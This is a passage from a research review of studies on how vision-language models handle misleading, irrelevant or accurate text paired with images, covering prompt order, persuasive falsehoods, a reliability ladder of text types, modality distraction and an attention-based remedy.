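| | Pixtral-12B | 91.5 | 23.5 | 35.6 |
| VQAv2 | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 99.2 | 70.0 | 85.0 |
| | Idefics3-8B | 97.5 | 66.9 | 95.0 |
| | Pixtral-12B | 97.1 | 61.7 | 75.8 |

Putting the image last helped in every row, by 12.1 to 28.1 points. Guessing between two options would give 50%, so GQA scores below 50% mean that the models followed the text more often than not. Two of the three models did so in either order. Order made little difference when the text was irrelevant, and usually little when it was true, although Idefics3 lost 6.3 points on GQA when the image came after a true description.

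Li and colleagues then looked into why the earlier study had found the opposite. Deng and colleagues had swapped the image with a block of text containing the description, the task instructions and the warning about errors, so the instructions moved along with the description. Li and colleagues reproduced the earlier pattern with that layout on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, where moving the image to the end lowered accuracy from 42.6% to 28.9%. They then fixed the same instructions and warning at the start of the prompt. With this change, moving the image to the end raised the share of image-based answers by 9.5 points, whereas in the original layout it had lowered the share by 28.6 points on the same questions. They didn't repeat the test on Phi3.5, and the caption of the figure showing this last comparison mentions only 20 examples. Still, the tests with fixed instructions all agree, and moving the instructions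 is the most likely cause of the reversal.

The cause of the order effect is unclear. A general preference for whatever comes last does not seem to explain it. When Li and colleagues removed the image and swapped the order of a true and a false text, the effect ranged from −11.4 to +55.6 points, with no consistent direction. Adding filler between the image and text strengthened the order effect in five of six cases and weakened it in the other.

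The order of image and text can't explain why InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision reported the image when asked for the caption. Hua and colleagues always put the image first, and that order favoured the text in Li and colleagues' tests. Placing the image after the retrieved text adds no overhead to a pipeline and seems worth trying, but the evidence comes from three open models that are all well behind current ones.

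### Persuasive text and retrieved text

Descriptions like the one about broccoli state a falsehood once, but a text can also include arguments for its false claim. In *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) wrote persuasive falsehoods for 920 questions that all eleven models they tested had answered correctly. They presented the dataset, ConText-VQA, at the computational linguistics conference EACL in March 2026.

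For each question, they picked the wrong option that the models had found most plausible on average. Gemini 2.5 Pro then wrote arguments for it in four styles. For a photograph in which the highest bird is flying, the repetition message repeats the wrong answer, "sitting". The logical message cites folded wings and a lack of motion blur, neither of which is real. The credibility message includes a claim of expertise in image processing, and the emotional message evokes the bird's calm. Every message includes an explicit statement that the correct answer is wrong. The table shows accuracy for six of the models after one such message, and the average over the four styles after up to four messages. Accuracy before the first message was 100%.

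| Model | Repetition | Logical | Credibility | Emotional | After four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.3 | 90.7 | 93.8 | 91.6 | 79.4 |
| GPT-4o | 26.4 | 79.6 | 86.3 | 87.4 | 66.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 81.8 | 42.6 | 59.1 | 73.9 | 56.6 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 75.0 | 43.4 | 54.8 | 63.3 | 36.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.3 | 10.5 | 16.6 | 23.3 | 22.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 16.9 | 14.0 | 16.7 | 17.5 | 12.0 |

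Across all eleven models and four styles, the first message cut accuracy to 51.7%, and later messages reduced it less. Accuracy could not rise after the first message because the researchers stopped asking a question once the model had got it wrong.

A model's accuracy in answering from images was a poor predictor of how well it resisted false text. Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered 86.7% of the original 2,000 questions correctly, slightly more than GPT-4o, but kept only 18.3% of its correct answers after four rounds. Larger models generally resisted better than smaller ones in the same family. After one message, InternVL3 averaged 42.1% with 1 billion parameters and 64.7% with 8 billion.

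Zhang and colleagues conclude that logical arguments best mislead open models and repetition best misleads proprietary ones, perhaps because companies train proprietary models so heavily to follow instructions. The claim about repetition holds for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. But Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted repetition far better than anything else, and GPT-4o mini did badly with every style of false text.

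Confidence measurements suggest that politeness alone does not explain why the models switched answers. After four rounds, InternVL3-8B assigned a probability in the highest range to more than a quarter of the false answers it had been argued into. Among questions where it kept the right answer, the share on which it was more than 99% confident fell from 84.9% before the first message to 38.8% after the fourth.

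These results aren't a good measure of the effect of a bad caption, because the falsehoods came from a user disputing the model's answer, and developers train models to take users' corrections seriously. The setting made a large difference for LLaVA-OneVision-7B, which tended to report what the image showed even when Hua and colleagues asked for the caption. Here, a logical argument changed its correct answer more than half the time. The models also ran with their "thinking" mode off, and turning it on might have helped some of them.

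*When Image and Text Disagree* (Catapang, July 2026) tests a setup closer to a retrieval pipeline. It introduces CMC-Bench, a set of 3,768 cases based on chart questions and college-level problems with images. Four open models received an image and retrieved text in one of four combinations: both support the right answer, only the image does, only the text does, or neither does. The case where only the text is right is useful because a model that ignores text would fail it.

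Accuracy was 17 to 46 percentage points lower when the image and text conflicted than when both were right. Catapang found that models often favored one source instead of working out which was right, and that those favoring text did especially badly when only the image was correct. The models also failed in different ways. Qwen3-VL-4B declined to answer in 31.7% of the conflicts, while Gemma-3n-E2B gave an answer that neither source supported in 51.9%. A single hallucination score would hide this difference, which matters because users can see when a model declines to answer but can't easily tell when it makes an answer up.

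### Warnings, and what the model's reasoning reveals

The losses Deng and colleagues reported occurred even though their prompts warned the models that the text might be wrong. Adding "Please focus on the image to answer the question" helped slightly. With corrupted text, it raised LLaVA-NeXT-7B's score from 28.7% to 34.3% and Qwen2-VL-7B's from 50.8% to 54.8%, and it barely lowered scores when the text was true.

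Zhang and colleagues added a stronger reminder to the system prompt, telling models to examine the image carefully and make sure that their answer matched it. With this reminder, average accuracy after one persuasive message rose from 69.9% to 74.6% for GPT-4o and from 84.6% to 89.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It also rose from 27.4% to 36.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 16.3% to 22.9% for GPT-4o mini, but these two models were still wrong most of the time. Order still mattered when Li and colleagues told their vision models to prefer the image in any conflict. Moving the image to the end made 89% to 145% as much difference as it had without that instruction.

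A warning seems to have more effect when it is inside the false text. In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (22 May 2026), Zhao, Shah and colleagues put a misleading caption before questions about counting and spatial relations. They tested five open models that other groups had fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-VL-7B with reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct final answers and encouraged written reasoning before them. They also tested four closed models: o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The last is the newest model named in any of these studies, and none of them includes a named model released since mid-2026.

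Wrong captions lowered accuracy substantially in the open models and less in the closed ones, with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview the most robust. Adding "But I might be wrong" to the caption restored much of the lost accuracy, often bringing the closed models nearly back to their normal level. In the open models, correct captions raised accuracy considerably, and the same disclaimer lowered it again. So the disclaimer made these models discount the caption whether it was true or false, and it didn't help them check it against the image. An operator who attached such a line to every retrieved passage would probably lose some of the benefit of the accurate ones.

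When Zhao and colleagues added an "I'm not sure" option, the open models chose it less than 10% of the time on average with a wrong caption, so they were not simply confused by the conflict. Accuracy didn't improve. The probability a model gave to the right option before it saw any caption helped predict which answers would survive. This measure scored between 0.64 and 0.73, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect prediction. That agrees with Deng and colleagues' finding that text has the most influence where the model is unsure of the image, but the measure is too weak for an operator to rely on when deciding which answers to trust.

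These models write out their reasoning, which can show signs of the caption's influence. The closed models often noted that the caption and the image disagreed, but some of them then tried to reconcile the two. In one case, the image showed a cooler, and the model reinterpreted it as a "bucket" to make the misleading caption correct. The two Gemini models sometimes described the conflict explicitly, then followed the image in some cases and the caption in others. When the open models answered correctly, their reasoning often ignored the caption entirely.

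Zhao and colleagues measure faithfulness by having another language model judge whether the conclusion of a model's reasoning matches its final answer. Closed models score higher than open ones. The measure only tests consistency, so an answer still counts as faithful if the model reasons from a false caption to a false conclusion and never mentions the caption. The paper doesn't report how often models that followed a false caption admitted doing so.

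## Which kinds of unreliable text do the most harm?

Most of the misleading texts in the previous section both disagreed with the image and pointed to a particular wrong answer. Le and colleagues built a test, the Textual Reliability Ladder, that separates these two faults. For each multiple-choice question, they keep the image, question and options fixed and change only the auxiliary text.

The ladder classifies texts by three properties: whether they agree with the image, whether they are relevant to the question, and whether they support one of the options. The test uses five combinations of these properties, plus a sixth condition in which the model gets no auxiliary text. In a made-up example, a photograph shows a cyclist standing on a flat road beside a bicycle with its chain hanging loose. The question is why the cyclist has stopped, and the options are a loose chain, a flat tyre,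 a red light and a phone call.

| Kind of text | Agrees with the image | Bears on the question | Supports | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | Yes | Yes | The right option | "The links have slipped off the front cog and dangle below the pedals." |
| Off-question | Yes | No | No option | "Poplars line the road, and the sky is grey." |
| Contradictory | No | Yes | No option | "The cyclist is resting at the top of a steep hill." |
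| Option-redirecting | No | Yes | One wrong option | "The rear rim is touching the asphalt, and a pump lies beside it." |
| Irrelevant | No | No | No option | "The island's lighthouse went into service in 1884." |

The option-redirecting text never mentions a flat tyre. Le and colleagues rejected any text that repeated an option's wording, so that a model could not find the answer by matching words.

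Because a text can support the right option, a wrong one or none, the three properties allow twelve combinations. Le and colleagues leave out five. One is text that agrees with the image and bears on the question but supports no option. Such text nearly always contains some evidence about the answer, and removing that evidence tends to leave text that no longer bears on the question. The other four are combinations in which a text supports an option without bearing on the question. Le and colleagues define support in relation to the question, so such a text could contain at most a stray cue, such as an option's wording.

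They don't discuss the other two combinations: false text that happens to support the right option, and true text that supports a wrong option, such as "The cyclist carries a pump on the frame." True text of this kind could do real harm, because checking it against the photograph would not reveal a problem.

Whether text counts as contradictory or option-redirecting depends on the list of options as well as the text. If the list included "resting after a climb", the sentence about the hill would count as option-redirecting. An open-ended question has no list, so a model could answer that the cyclist is resting. A finding that contradictory text is harmless in multiple choice therefore may not hold when the model writes its own answer.

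### How the ladder test worked

Le and colleagues drew 1,000 questions from each of four datasets. A-OKVQA has questions about photographs that require outside knowledge, ScienceQA has school science questions, VCR has questions that require commonsense judgments about scenes with people, and Causal-VidQA has questions about short videos, which the models received as a few still frames. The six models were the 3B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5-VL and the 4B and 8B versions of both Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5. In the prompt, the researchers warned the models that the text might be irrelevant, incomplete or inaccurate, and told them to use it with caution.

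The faithful texts came from the datasets' annotations, and the irrelevant ones from Wikipedia articles. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the rest. For an option-redirecting text, it received the right answer and the faithful text as a pattern, then wrote a similar text for a wrong option picked at random. For a contradictory text, it received the question but not the image, so the researchers had to confirm the contradiction afterwards. Two people independently checked every text, and only those both approved stayed in the test. When a faithful text failed the check, the researchers dropped the whole question instead of editing the text.

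They matched each option-redirecting text in length to the faithful text for the same question, but did not closely match the lengths of the other kinds of text. On ScienceQA, faithful texts averaged 56 tokens (words or pieces of words) and option-redirecting texts averaged 53, while contradictory texts averaged only 6. Comparing option-redirecting with contradictory text therefore also means comparing something like a full explanation with a short remark. Length alone is an unlikely cause of harm, though, because the irrelevant texts were longer than the option-redirecting ones on the other three datasets.

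### One kind of text does nearly all the damage

The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over the six models.

| Dataset | No text | Faithful | Off-question | Irrelevant | Contradictory | Option-redirecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | 84.1 | 97.1 | 83.7 | 84.2 | 84.2 | 45.5 |
| VCR | 68.4 | 82.4 | 67.9 | 68.0 | 68.0 | 47.8 |
| A-OKVQA | 84.8 | 92.0 | 84.7 | 84.8 | 84.6 | 64.5 |
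| Causal-VidQA | 71.2 | 77.9 | 71.7 | 71.0 | 70.9 | 60.7 |
| All four | 77.1 | 87.3 | 77.0 | 77.0 | 76.9 | 54.6 |

In Le and colleagues' test, off-question, irrelevant and contradictory text each changed average accuracy by less than half a point, and none of them changed any model's score on any dataset by more than two points. These results show hardly any gradient, although Le and colleagues describe a clear one from reliable to unreliable text, in which contradictory text does more harm than off-question text. Option-redirecting text lowered the average by 22.5 points. In this test, text could be false about the very thing the question asked and still do almost no harm if it supported none of the available options.

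The largest accuracy drop in the results was 54.0 percentage points, for InternVL3.5-8B on ScienceQA, which scored 89.9% without text and 35.9% with option-redirecting text. The paper's abstract gives the largest drop as 53.1%, but this is the percentage-point drop for InternVL3.5-4B on the same questions, from 88.6% to 35.5%, a loss of 60% of its original score. The smallest drop was 5.8 points, for Qwen3-VL-4B on the videos.

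On average, option-redirecting text reduced accuracy by more than twice as much as faithful text increased it. If a source supplied only these two kinds, adding its text would reduce average accuracy once more than about 31% of the texts were option-redirecting. The threshold is probably lower for ordinary captions, because the faithful texts here are annotations that support the right answer, and few captions help as much.

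ScienceQA had the largest losses and by far the longest texts. Its option-redirecting texts imitate explanations, so they may work the same way as the logical arguments that Zhang and colleagues used to make models change correct answers. But the datasets also differ in many other ways, and nobody has varied the length of the option-redirecting texts while keeping the questions the same.

### Where the wrong answers go

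Le and colleagues also counted how often each model picked the wrong option that the text supported. The share ranged from 14.3% of questions (Qwen3-VL-4B on the videos) to 63.8% (InternVL3.5-4B on ScienceQA). These choices made up 99% of InternVL3.5-4B's errors on ScienceQA, but many ScienceQA questions have only two options, and therefore only one possible wrong answer.

A-OKVQA is a better test because every question has four options. With option-redirecting text, InternVL3.5-4B answered 53.4% of the questions wrongly. It chose the wrong option supported by the text on 46.8% of the questions, which accounts for almost nine in ten of its errors. Le and colleagues don't report how often the models chose that option without the text, but we can estimate it. InternVL3.5-4B answered 17.2% of the questions wrongly without text. The researchers picked the option to support at random from the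 three wrong ones, so about a third of those errors, or 6% of all questions, should have matched it by chance. The text therefore raised the rate from roughly 6% to 46.8%. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the most accurate model on this dataset without text, the same calculation gives a rise from about 4% to 18.2%.

Text that steers models toward a particular wrong option is a problem for anyone who relies on agreement between several models, or several runs of one model, to catch mistakes. Models that receive the same text would tend to agree on that option, whereas confused models would spread their errors across the options.

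### Larger models were not reliably safer

In the previous section, larger LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL3 models generally resisted false text better than smaller ones from the same family. In the ladder results, however, option-redirecting text lowered the larger model's score more in eleven of twelve comparisons between a smaller and a larger model of the same family on the same dataset. For example, Qwen2.5-VL lost 23.8 points on ScienceQA at 3B and 44.0 points at 7B.

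Larger models usually start from a higher score, so they have more accuracy to lose. The larger model's final accuracy was higher in eight of the twelve comparisons, though by less than a point in six of those eight. Model family made a much bigger difference than size. On A-OKVQA, the 4B Qwen3-VL model kept 74.6% accuracy, while the 4B InternVL3.5 model kept 46.6%. All six models are small by current standards, and their range of 3 to 8 billion parameters is too narrow to predict the behaviour of models many times larger. Le and colleagues also tested steering the models' internal activations, which recovered part of the lost accuracy.

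### Irrelevant text that comes close to an answer

Cai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Modality Interference in Multimodal Large Language Models*, found a similar divide with fifteen models. They preceded questions about images with either unrelated scientific facts or false descriptions that linked a wrong answer option to the image. Only the false descriptions made accuracy collapse.

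Research on text-only retrieval suggests a middle ground that the ladder doesn't cover. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, studied passages that do not contain the answer to a question. They told a language model to reply "NO-RESPONSE" if a passage lacked the answer, and scored each passage by

distracting effect = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | question, passage)

where P is the probability the model gives to that reply. For the question of when Abraham Lincoln was born, one of their example passages gives the birth date of his son Robert. The passage is accurate and doesn't answer the question, but it contains a date next to the name Lincoln, and a careless reader could easily copy it.

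Amiraz and colleagues found that the irrelevant passages a retriever ranked highest had the largest distracting effect. Adding a reranker increased the average effect among the top results. Search systems rank passages higher when they look like answers, so the irrelevant passages they return also tend to mislead the generator. Passages with a larger effect reduced accuracy more, even when the prompt also contained a passage with the right answer. A model that ignores the passage and answers from memory also counts as distracted, so the researchers use the distraction score only to compare passages for the same question.

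*MUDDLE* (2026) makes the same distinction for multimodal documents, testing unrelated ones separately from those on a similar topic. The ladder has no equivalent of the passage about Robert Lincoln. Le and colleagues filtered out irrelevant texts that overlapped with the question or the options, and told Gemini to keep the off-question texts free of any detail that might bear on the answer. Their finding that such text is harmless therefore applies to the mildest examples, which would be less common in the results of a real search.

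### Captions that describe the right image but not the answer

A caption can be accurate and describe the right image, yet omit the detail needed to answer the question. In *Moground*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how often adding such a caption turns a model's correct answer into a wrong one. They call this modality distraction, which occurs when a model answers correctly from one input alone but incorrectly when it also receives irrelevant content from another.

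To measure it, Zhou and colleagues needed questions that only one input could answer. They started with existing captioned photographs, charts, paintings and radiology scans. Gemini 3 Flash or Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote four-option questions for them, and the same model then answered each question from the image alone, from the caption alone and from both. A question counted as answerable only from the image if the model was right with the image and with both, but wrong with the caption alone. In one example, the caption of a painting discusses scenes from Greek mythology, and the question asks for the colour of a flag on a mast. The reverse rule selected questions answerable only from the caption. This filtering rejected 74.5% of the 14,373 candidate questions.

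A wrong answer from the caption shows only that one model failed to find the answer there. The researchers therefore had the other model repeat the test on 240 questions, and its answers matched the labels 94% of the time. Two of the researchers also checked 250 questions by hand and judged that the single-source property held for 97.6% and 96.8% of them. The seven models they later tested did no better than chance on the image questions when given only the caption. The main dataset, MoGround-Base, has 3,418 questions.

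The table shows how the models' answers to the image questions changed when Zhou and colleagues added the caption. "Broken" counts questions that a model got right from the image and wrong with the caption, and "fixed" counts the reverse.

| Model | Accuracy from the image alone (%) | Broken | Fixed | Flip rate (%) | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 88 | 61 | 37 | 3.4 | −1.2 |
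| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 87 | 96 | 39 | 5.4 | −2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 82 | 109 | 45 | 6.4 | −3.1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 78 | 95 | 58 | 5.9 | −1.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 71 | 133 | 69 | 9.1 | −3.1 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 68 | 152 | 98 | 10.8 | −2.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 46 | 128 | 107 | 13.6 | −1.0 |

### Why a flip rate is not a fall in accuracy

The flip rate is the number of broken answers divided by the number of questions the model got right from the image. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 50 right from the image alone. With the caption, 10 of those 50 become wrong, and 8 of the other 50 become right. The flip rate is 10/50, or 20%, but accuracy falls only from 50% to 48%. In general,

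fall in accuracy = A · d − (1 − A) · r

where A is the accuracy from the image alone, d is the flip rate, and r is the share of wrong answers that the caption fixes. In the example this gives 0.5 · 0.20 − 0.5 · 0.16 = 0.02, or two points.

The choice of measure can change which model looks better. LLaVA-1.5-7B had four times the flip rate of InternVL3-8B but lost slightly less accuracy, because the captions corrected nearly as many of its answers as they made wrong. Cai and colleagues also measure the share of all questions on which the answer changes at all. In the example, this share would be at least 18%, and higher if some wrong answers changed to different wrong answers.

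The caption doesn't contain the answer, so the fixed answers suggest that almost any extra text causes a model to guess again where it was unsure. Zhou and colleagues tested for this by replacing each caption with other text of the same length. The average flip rate was 7.8% with the true caption, 5.8% with a caption from another image in the same collection, 5.6% with the true caption's words shuffled, and 3.6% with a bland sentence repeated to fill the space. They conclude that the caption's content matters, and the true caption did flip the most answers for every model. But the filler produced nearly half as many flips as the true caption, so a large part of what they measure as distraction occurs regardless of the text's content.

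These results also help reconcile MoGround with the ladder. Le and colleagues report only accuracy, which would not reveal that some right answers had become wrong if a similar number of wrong answers had become right. An irrelevant caption may barely change a system's average score and still change which users get a wrong answer.

### Weak answers flip most easily

Zhou and colleagues call a model's accuracy from one input alone its grounding strength in that input. Across 70 combinations of model, kind of material and input, the flip rate fell as grounding strength rose, with a correlation of r = −0.90. The line that fits best is approximately

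flip rate = 27 − 0.26 · grounding strength

with both in percent. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, at 46%, the line gives 15%, and the measured rate was 13.6%. For InternVL3-8B, at 88%, it gives 4%, and the measured rate was 3.4%.

The 70 combinations come from only seven models, and 28 of them use caption questions from MoGround-Base. The models nearly always got these questions right and almost never changed their answers when an image was added. These 28 combinations cluster at one end of the line and strengthen the correlation, which was −0.82 for image questions alone. Zhou and colleagues got better evidence of a causal link by shrinking the input images step by step, which gave each model less visual detail. As a model's accuracy fell, its flip rate rose (r = −0.91).

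Guessing alone would produce some of this relation. Suppose a model can work out some answers and picks one of four options at random for the rest. To score 46%, it would need to work out 28% of the answers and guess another 18% correctly, so about two in five of its right answers would be lucky guesses. At 88%, only about one in twenty would be. Lucky guesses are easy to overturn, and weaker models have more of them. Real models don't divide so neatly between working out answers and guessing, but the arithmetic shows why a weaker model would flip more often even if it relied on captions no more than a stronger one.

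Measurements inside the models fit this explanation. Before adding the caption, Zhou and colleagues recorded the margin between a model's score for the right option and its highest score for a wrong one. These scores are logits, so the difference between two of them is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. If a model gives the right option a probability of 40% and the next best 35%, the margin is 0.13. At 90% and 5%, it is 2.9, so the caption would have to shift the scores more than twenty times as far to change the answer. On MoGround-Base, the margin predicted which answers would flip, scoring 0.87 where chance is 0.5. The similar measure in Zhao and colleagues' study was a weaker predictor, possibly because a false caption can overturn even answers given with fairly high confidence.

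Zhou and colleagues then estimated how likely the model was to choose each answer at each layer, or successive stage, of its computation. The four options stayed about equally likely until a layer between 45% and 89% of the way through, where one quickly took over. For distracted questions, that answer was wrong, and the probability of the right one dropped below 25%, lower than if the caption had only left the model undecided. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, replacing the internal state at such a layer with the state from the image-only run restored the right answer in 93.5% of distracted cases, compared with 24.3% when the state came from a different question. Removing features shared by many distracted questions worked no better than removing random ones, which suggests that there is no single "distraction" signal to switch off.

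### When the image distracts from the text

The caption questions in MoGround-Base were too easy to show whether irrelevant images also mislead models. For a harder test, Zhou and colleagues took image questions from A-OKVQA and reading-comprehension questions from RACE, a set of English exams. They paired each image question with an irrelevant caption and each exam passage with an irrelevant image.

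In five of the seven models, adding an image to a passage flipped more answers than adding a caption to an image. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the rates were 8.8% and 5.3%. For InternVL3-8B, the difference could be chance, since its confidence interval touched zero. The other two models, both Qwen2.5-VL, showed the usual pattern, in which text interferes with vision. Models tended to be more easily distracted in whichever modality they handled less accurately, and the gap between their two accuracies correlated with the gap between their two flip rates (r = 0.86).

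Zhou and colleagues conclude that the direction of distraction depends on the individual model, but the choice of questions clearly matters too. The passages were harder than the captions in MoGround-Base, while the A-OKVQA image questions were easier for most of these models than the MoGround-Base ones. LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 85% on the A-OKVQA questions from the image alone, compared with 46% on MoGround-Base. A different pair of question sets could easily have reversed the direction for some models. Still, the result agrees with Hua and colleagues' conclusion that text doesn't always override the image.

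### Captions that tempt without lying

Zhou and colleagues also wrote 125 harder captions by hand and used them only for testing. Sixty-three of them accompany questions that only the image can answer. The captions mention wrong options without stating that any of them is the answer. For example, one question asks what appears at the top of a painting of St Petersburg. Its caption mentions the three wrong options, the sun, eagles and pigeons, in remarks about the city's weather and the symbolism of birds. It doesn't mention the right option, a patch of fading grey.

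This is close to the combination missing from the ladder: text that supports a wrong option without contradicting the image. On average, the seven open models changed 27.4% of their correct answers, and LLaVA-1.5-7B changed 55.6%. The models averaged 75% accuracy from the image alone, and the line fitted to the other data predicts a flip rate of 7.5% at that accuracy. The caption's wording therefore mattered far more than grounding strength would suggest, although 63 questions is a small sample.

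Zhou and colleagues also tested the same captions on Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, which provide the only evidence here from recent proprietary models. The two models scored 87% and 95% from the image alone and had flip rates of 9.1% and 11.7%. Zhou and colleagues say that both models fit the relation with grounding strength. Both flipped less often than the open models' average, but the more accurate model flipped more often, and both rates are well above the 2% to 4% that the line predicts. With 63 questions, the flip rates correspond to about five and seven changed answers, too few to rank the two models.

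### How often harmful text turns up by accident

Le and colleagues had to create their option-redirecting texts, so their results don't show how common such text is. MoGround offers a rough estimate because Zhou and colleagues retrieved its captions for the A-OKVQA questions from a large web collection, based on their similarity to the text of each question. They then asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to find any captions that weren't truly irrelevant. It rejected 9.6%. It judged that 5.8% of all the captions asserted a wrong option and 3.7% gave away the right one.

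The judge was probably too strict. Two researchers checked 50 rejected captions, and one confirmed the problem in 50% of the usable cases and the other in 67%. Those rates would reduce the total to about 5% or 6%. These captions also described other images, and the search looked only for similar wording. A retriever that also compared images would return a different mix.

Even so, the figures show that ordinary search can unintentionally return text that redirects a model to a wrong option. If 5.8% of the texts in a pipeline did as much damage as those in the ladder test, overall accuracy would fall by about 1.3 points. Irrelevant captions in MoGround lowered accuracy by a similar amount, but here the wrong answers would cluster on the options that the texts happened to support.

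## Why does added text, even when accurate, make a model misread the image?

Accurate, relevant text can also make a model misread an image. For example, a model can describe a chest X-ray correctly from the image alone, then describe it wrongly when the prompt also includes the radiologist's report on that X-ray. Jung and Wang (2026), in *The Cost of Context*, use the term "recorruption" for cases where a model abandons a correct answer after receiving accurate retrieved text.

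### How often it happens

Jung and Wang tested six open models on three tasks. Two medical models wrote impressions of chest X-rays. Two general models wrote a short story about a person in a photograph and were scored on whether "he" or "she" matched the gender recorded for that person. Two satellite-image models named the type of land shown. In the table, the degradation rate is the share of right answers that became wrong when the text was added, and the correction rate is the share of wrong answers that became right. An X-ray description can be partly right, so for that task the two rates are the average points lost and gained. All figures are percentages.

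| Task | Model | Accuracy without text | Accuracy with text | Degradation rate | Correction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays | MedGemma-4B | 63.8 | 66.3 | 13.6 | 28.0 |
| | CheXagent-8B | 65.5 | 64.6 | 10.4 | 15.9 |
| Photographs | Qwen2.5-VL | 84.9 | 84.3 | 5.4 | 26.6 |
| | DeepSeek-VL-7B | 90.2 | 90.9 | 2.6 | 31.1 |
| Satellite images | SkySenseGPT | 68.9 | 65.7 | 24.8 | 44.7 |
| | EarthDial | 93.1 | 91.3 | 6.5 | 60.8 |

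Accuracy fell in four of the six models, even though the correction rate was higher than the degradation rate in all of them. This happened because a model that is usually right has more right answers that can become wrong than wrong answers that can be corrected.

None of the three tests gave a model one accurate passage containing the answer and no other text. In the X-ray and satellite tests, the accurate document was one of five, and the other four described other patients or other kinds of land. In the photograph test, the text was a gender-neutral Wikipedia introduction to the person's occupation, which is accurate but doesn't help the model choose the pronoun.

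The other four documents could account for much of the damage. In *The Illusion of Grounding*, Basavaraj R M and Chandel (2026) asked four open models about objects, colours and positions in photographs. With a true caption in the prompt, the models answered 92.5% to 94.2% of questions correctly. They then added copies of the caption with the answer swapped for a similar wrong one. Each doubling of the number of documents lowered the log-odds of a right answer (the logarithm of right answers divided by wrong ones) by 0.56 for InternVL3-8B and by more for the other three. If that slope holds from the starting score, four false copies would lower InternVL3-8B's accuracy from 93% to roughly 78%. Another patient's report contradicts an X-ray less directly than these copies contradict a photograph, but it can still name a condition that the X-ray doesn't show.

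### Two changes in attention

Jung and Wang look for the cause in attention, the operation that moves information between positions in a model's input. The input consists of tokens, which for an image are small patches. At each layer, the model scores how relevant every earlier token is to the current one and converts the scores s into weights:

weight of token i = exp(s_i) / sum of exp(s_j) over all available tokens j

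The current token then takes in a mixture of the other tokens' contents in these proportions. Many attention heads do this in parallel, each with its own scores.

The attention weights always add up to 1, so every added token takes some weight from the rest. Suppose a prompt has 500 image tokens and 100 question tokens, all with equal scores. The image gets 83% of the weight. If a pipeline adds 900 tokens of retrieved text with the same scores, the image's share falls to 33%, even though its scores haven't changed.

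Jung and Wang measured attention at the last token of the prompt, from which the model predicts the first word of its answer. Their first measure, visual attention mass, is the total weight on the image tokens. The second, sharpness, shows how concentrated that weight is within the image:

sharpness = 1 − entropy of the image weights / log(number of image tokens)

The sharpness calculation first rescales the image weights to add up to 1. With four image tokens, equal weights give a sharpness of 0, and putting all the weight on one token gives 1. Weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give about 0.32.

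Mass and sharpness both fell when the researchers added retrieved text. They acknowledge that a longer prompt would reduce the mass anyway. The fall in sharpness is better evidence because the rescaling removes the effect of length, so the text must have changed how the scores varied across the image. They call the result "visual blindness", a strong term given that the model still has access to the image.

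Second, the medical models' answers shared the most wording with the last part of the retrieved text and very little with the beginning and middle. The models were also more accurate when the relevant finding appeared only in the last fifth of the text. Jung and Wang grouped existing cases by where the finding appeared, rather than moving the same finding to different positions, so the groups may differ in other ways.

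Attention mass and sharpness looked the same whether the model's answer with the text was right or wrong. Jung and Wang infer that many right answers are coincidences, in which the model copied from the end of the text, where the answer happened to be. But the result also weakens their explanation, because if attention to the image falls equally in both cases, the fall can't explain which answers go wrong. At most, it makes every answer more fragile, and something else determines which ones change. A likely candidate is grounding strength, the model's accuracy from the image alone. Among the four models in the photograph and satellite tests, SkySenseGPT had by far the lowest accuracy without text and by far the highest degradation rate.

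### A remedy that restores attention to the image

Changing attention directly is a better test than measuring it. Jung and Wang's method, BAIR (Bottleneck Attention Intervention for Recovery), needs no training and works in four steps:

1. Run the model on the image and question without the retrieved text, and record the visual attention mass and sharpness in each head.
2. Run it again with the text, and adjust the image scores at the last prompt token until the sharpness matches the recorded value.
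3. Add the same number to every image score, which restores the mass and leaves the sharpness alone.
4. Lower the scores of text tokens near the start or end of the text if that end has above-average scores. The penalty shrinks to zero toward the middle.

The number in step 3 is

shift = log(M / (1 − M)) + log(T) − log(V)

where M is the recorded mass, and T and V are the sums of exp(score) over the text tokens and the image tokens. Suppose the image had half the weight before the text arrived and has a fifth now. Then T is four times V, and the shift is log 4, or about 1.4. An operator also sets how much of the correction to apply. For MedGemma, applying half of it worked best, so full restoration of attention was not the ideal.

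BAIR raised accuracy in all six models, from 0.1 points in DeepSeek-VL to 4.2 points in Qwen2.5-VL. It lowered the correction rate in every model except Qwen2.5-VL, so restoring attention to the image usually reduced the text's benefit. Even with BAIR, both satellite models did worse with text than without it. The extra run added 10% to the running time on X-rays and 5% on photographs.

The next table compares the degradation rate, in percent, under BAIR and two older methods. MS-PoE changes how the model encodes token positions, and LongLLMLingua shortens the retrieved text.

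| Model | Text only | BAIR | MS-PoE | LongLLMLingua |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 13.6 | 8.4 | 7.9 | 12.8 |
| CheXagent-8B | 10.4 | 6.0 | 6.6 | 13.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 5.4 | 4.6 | 8.6 | 6.3 |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 2.6 | 2.5 | 3.8 | 6.5 |
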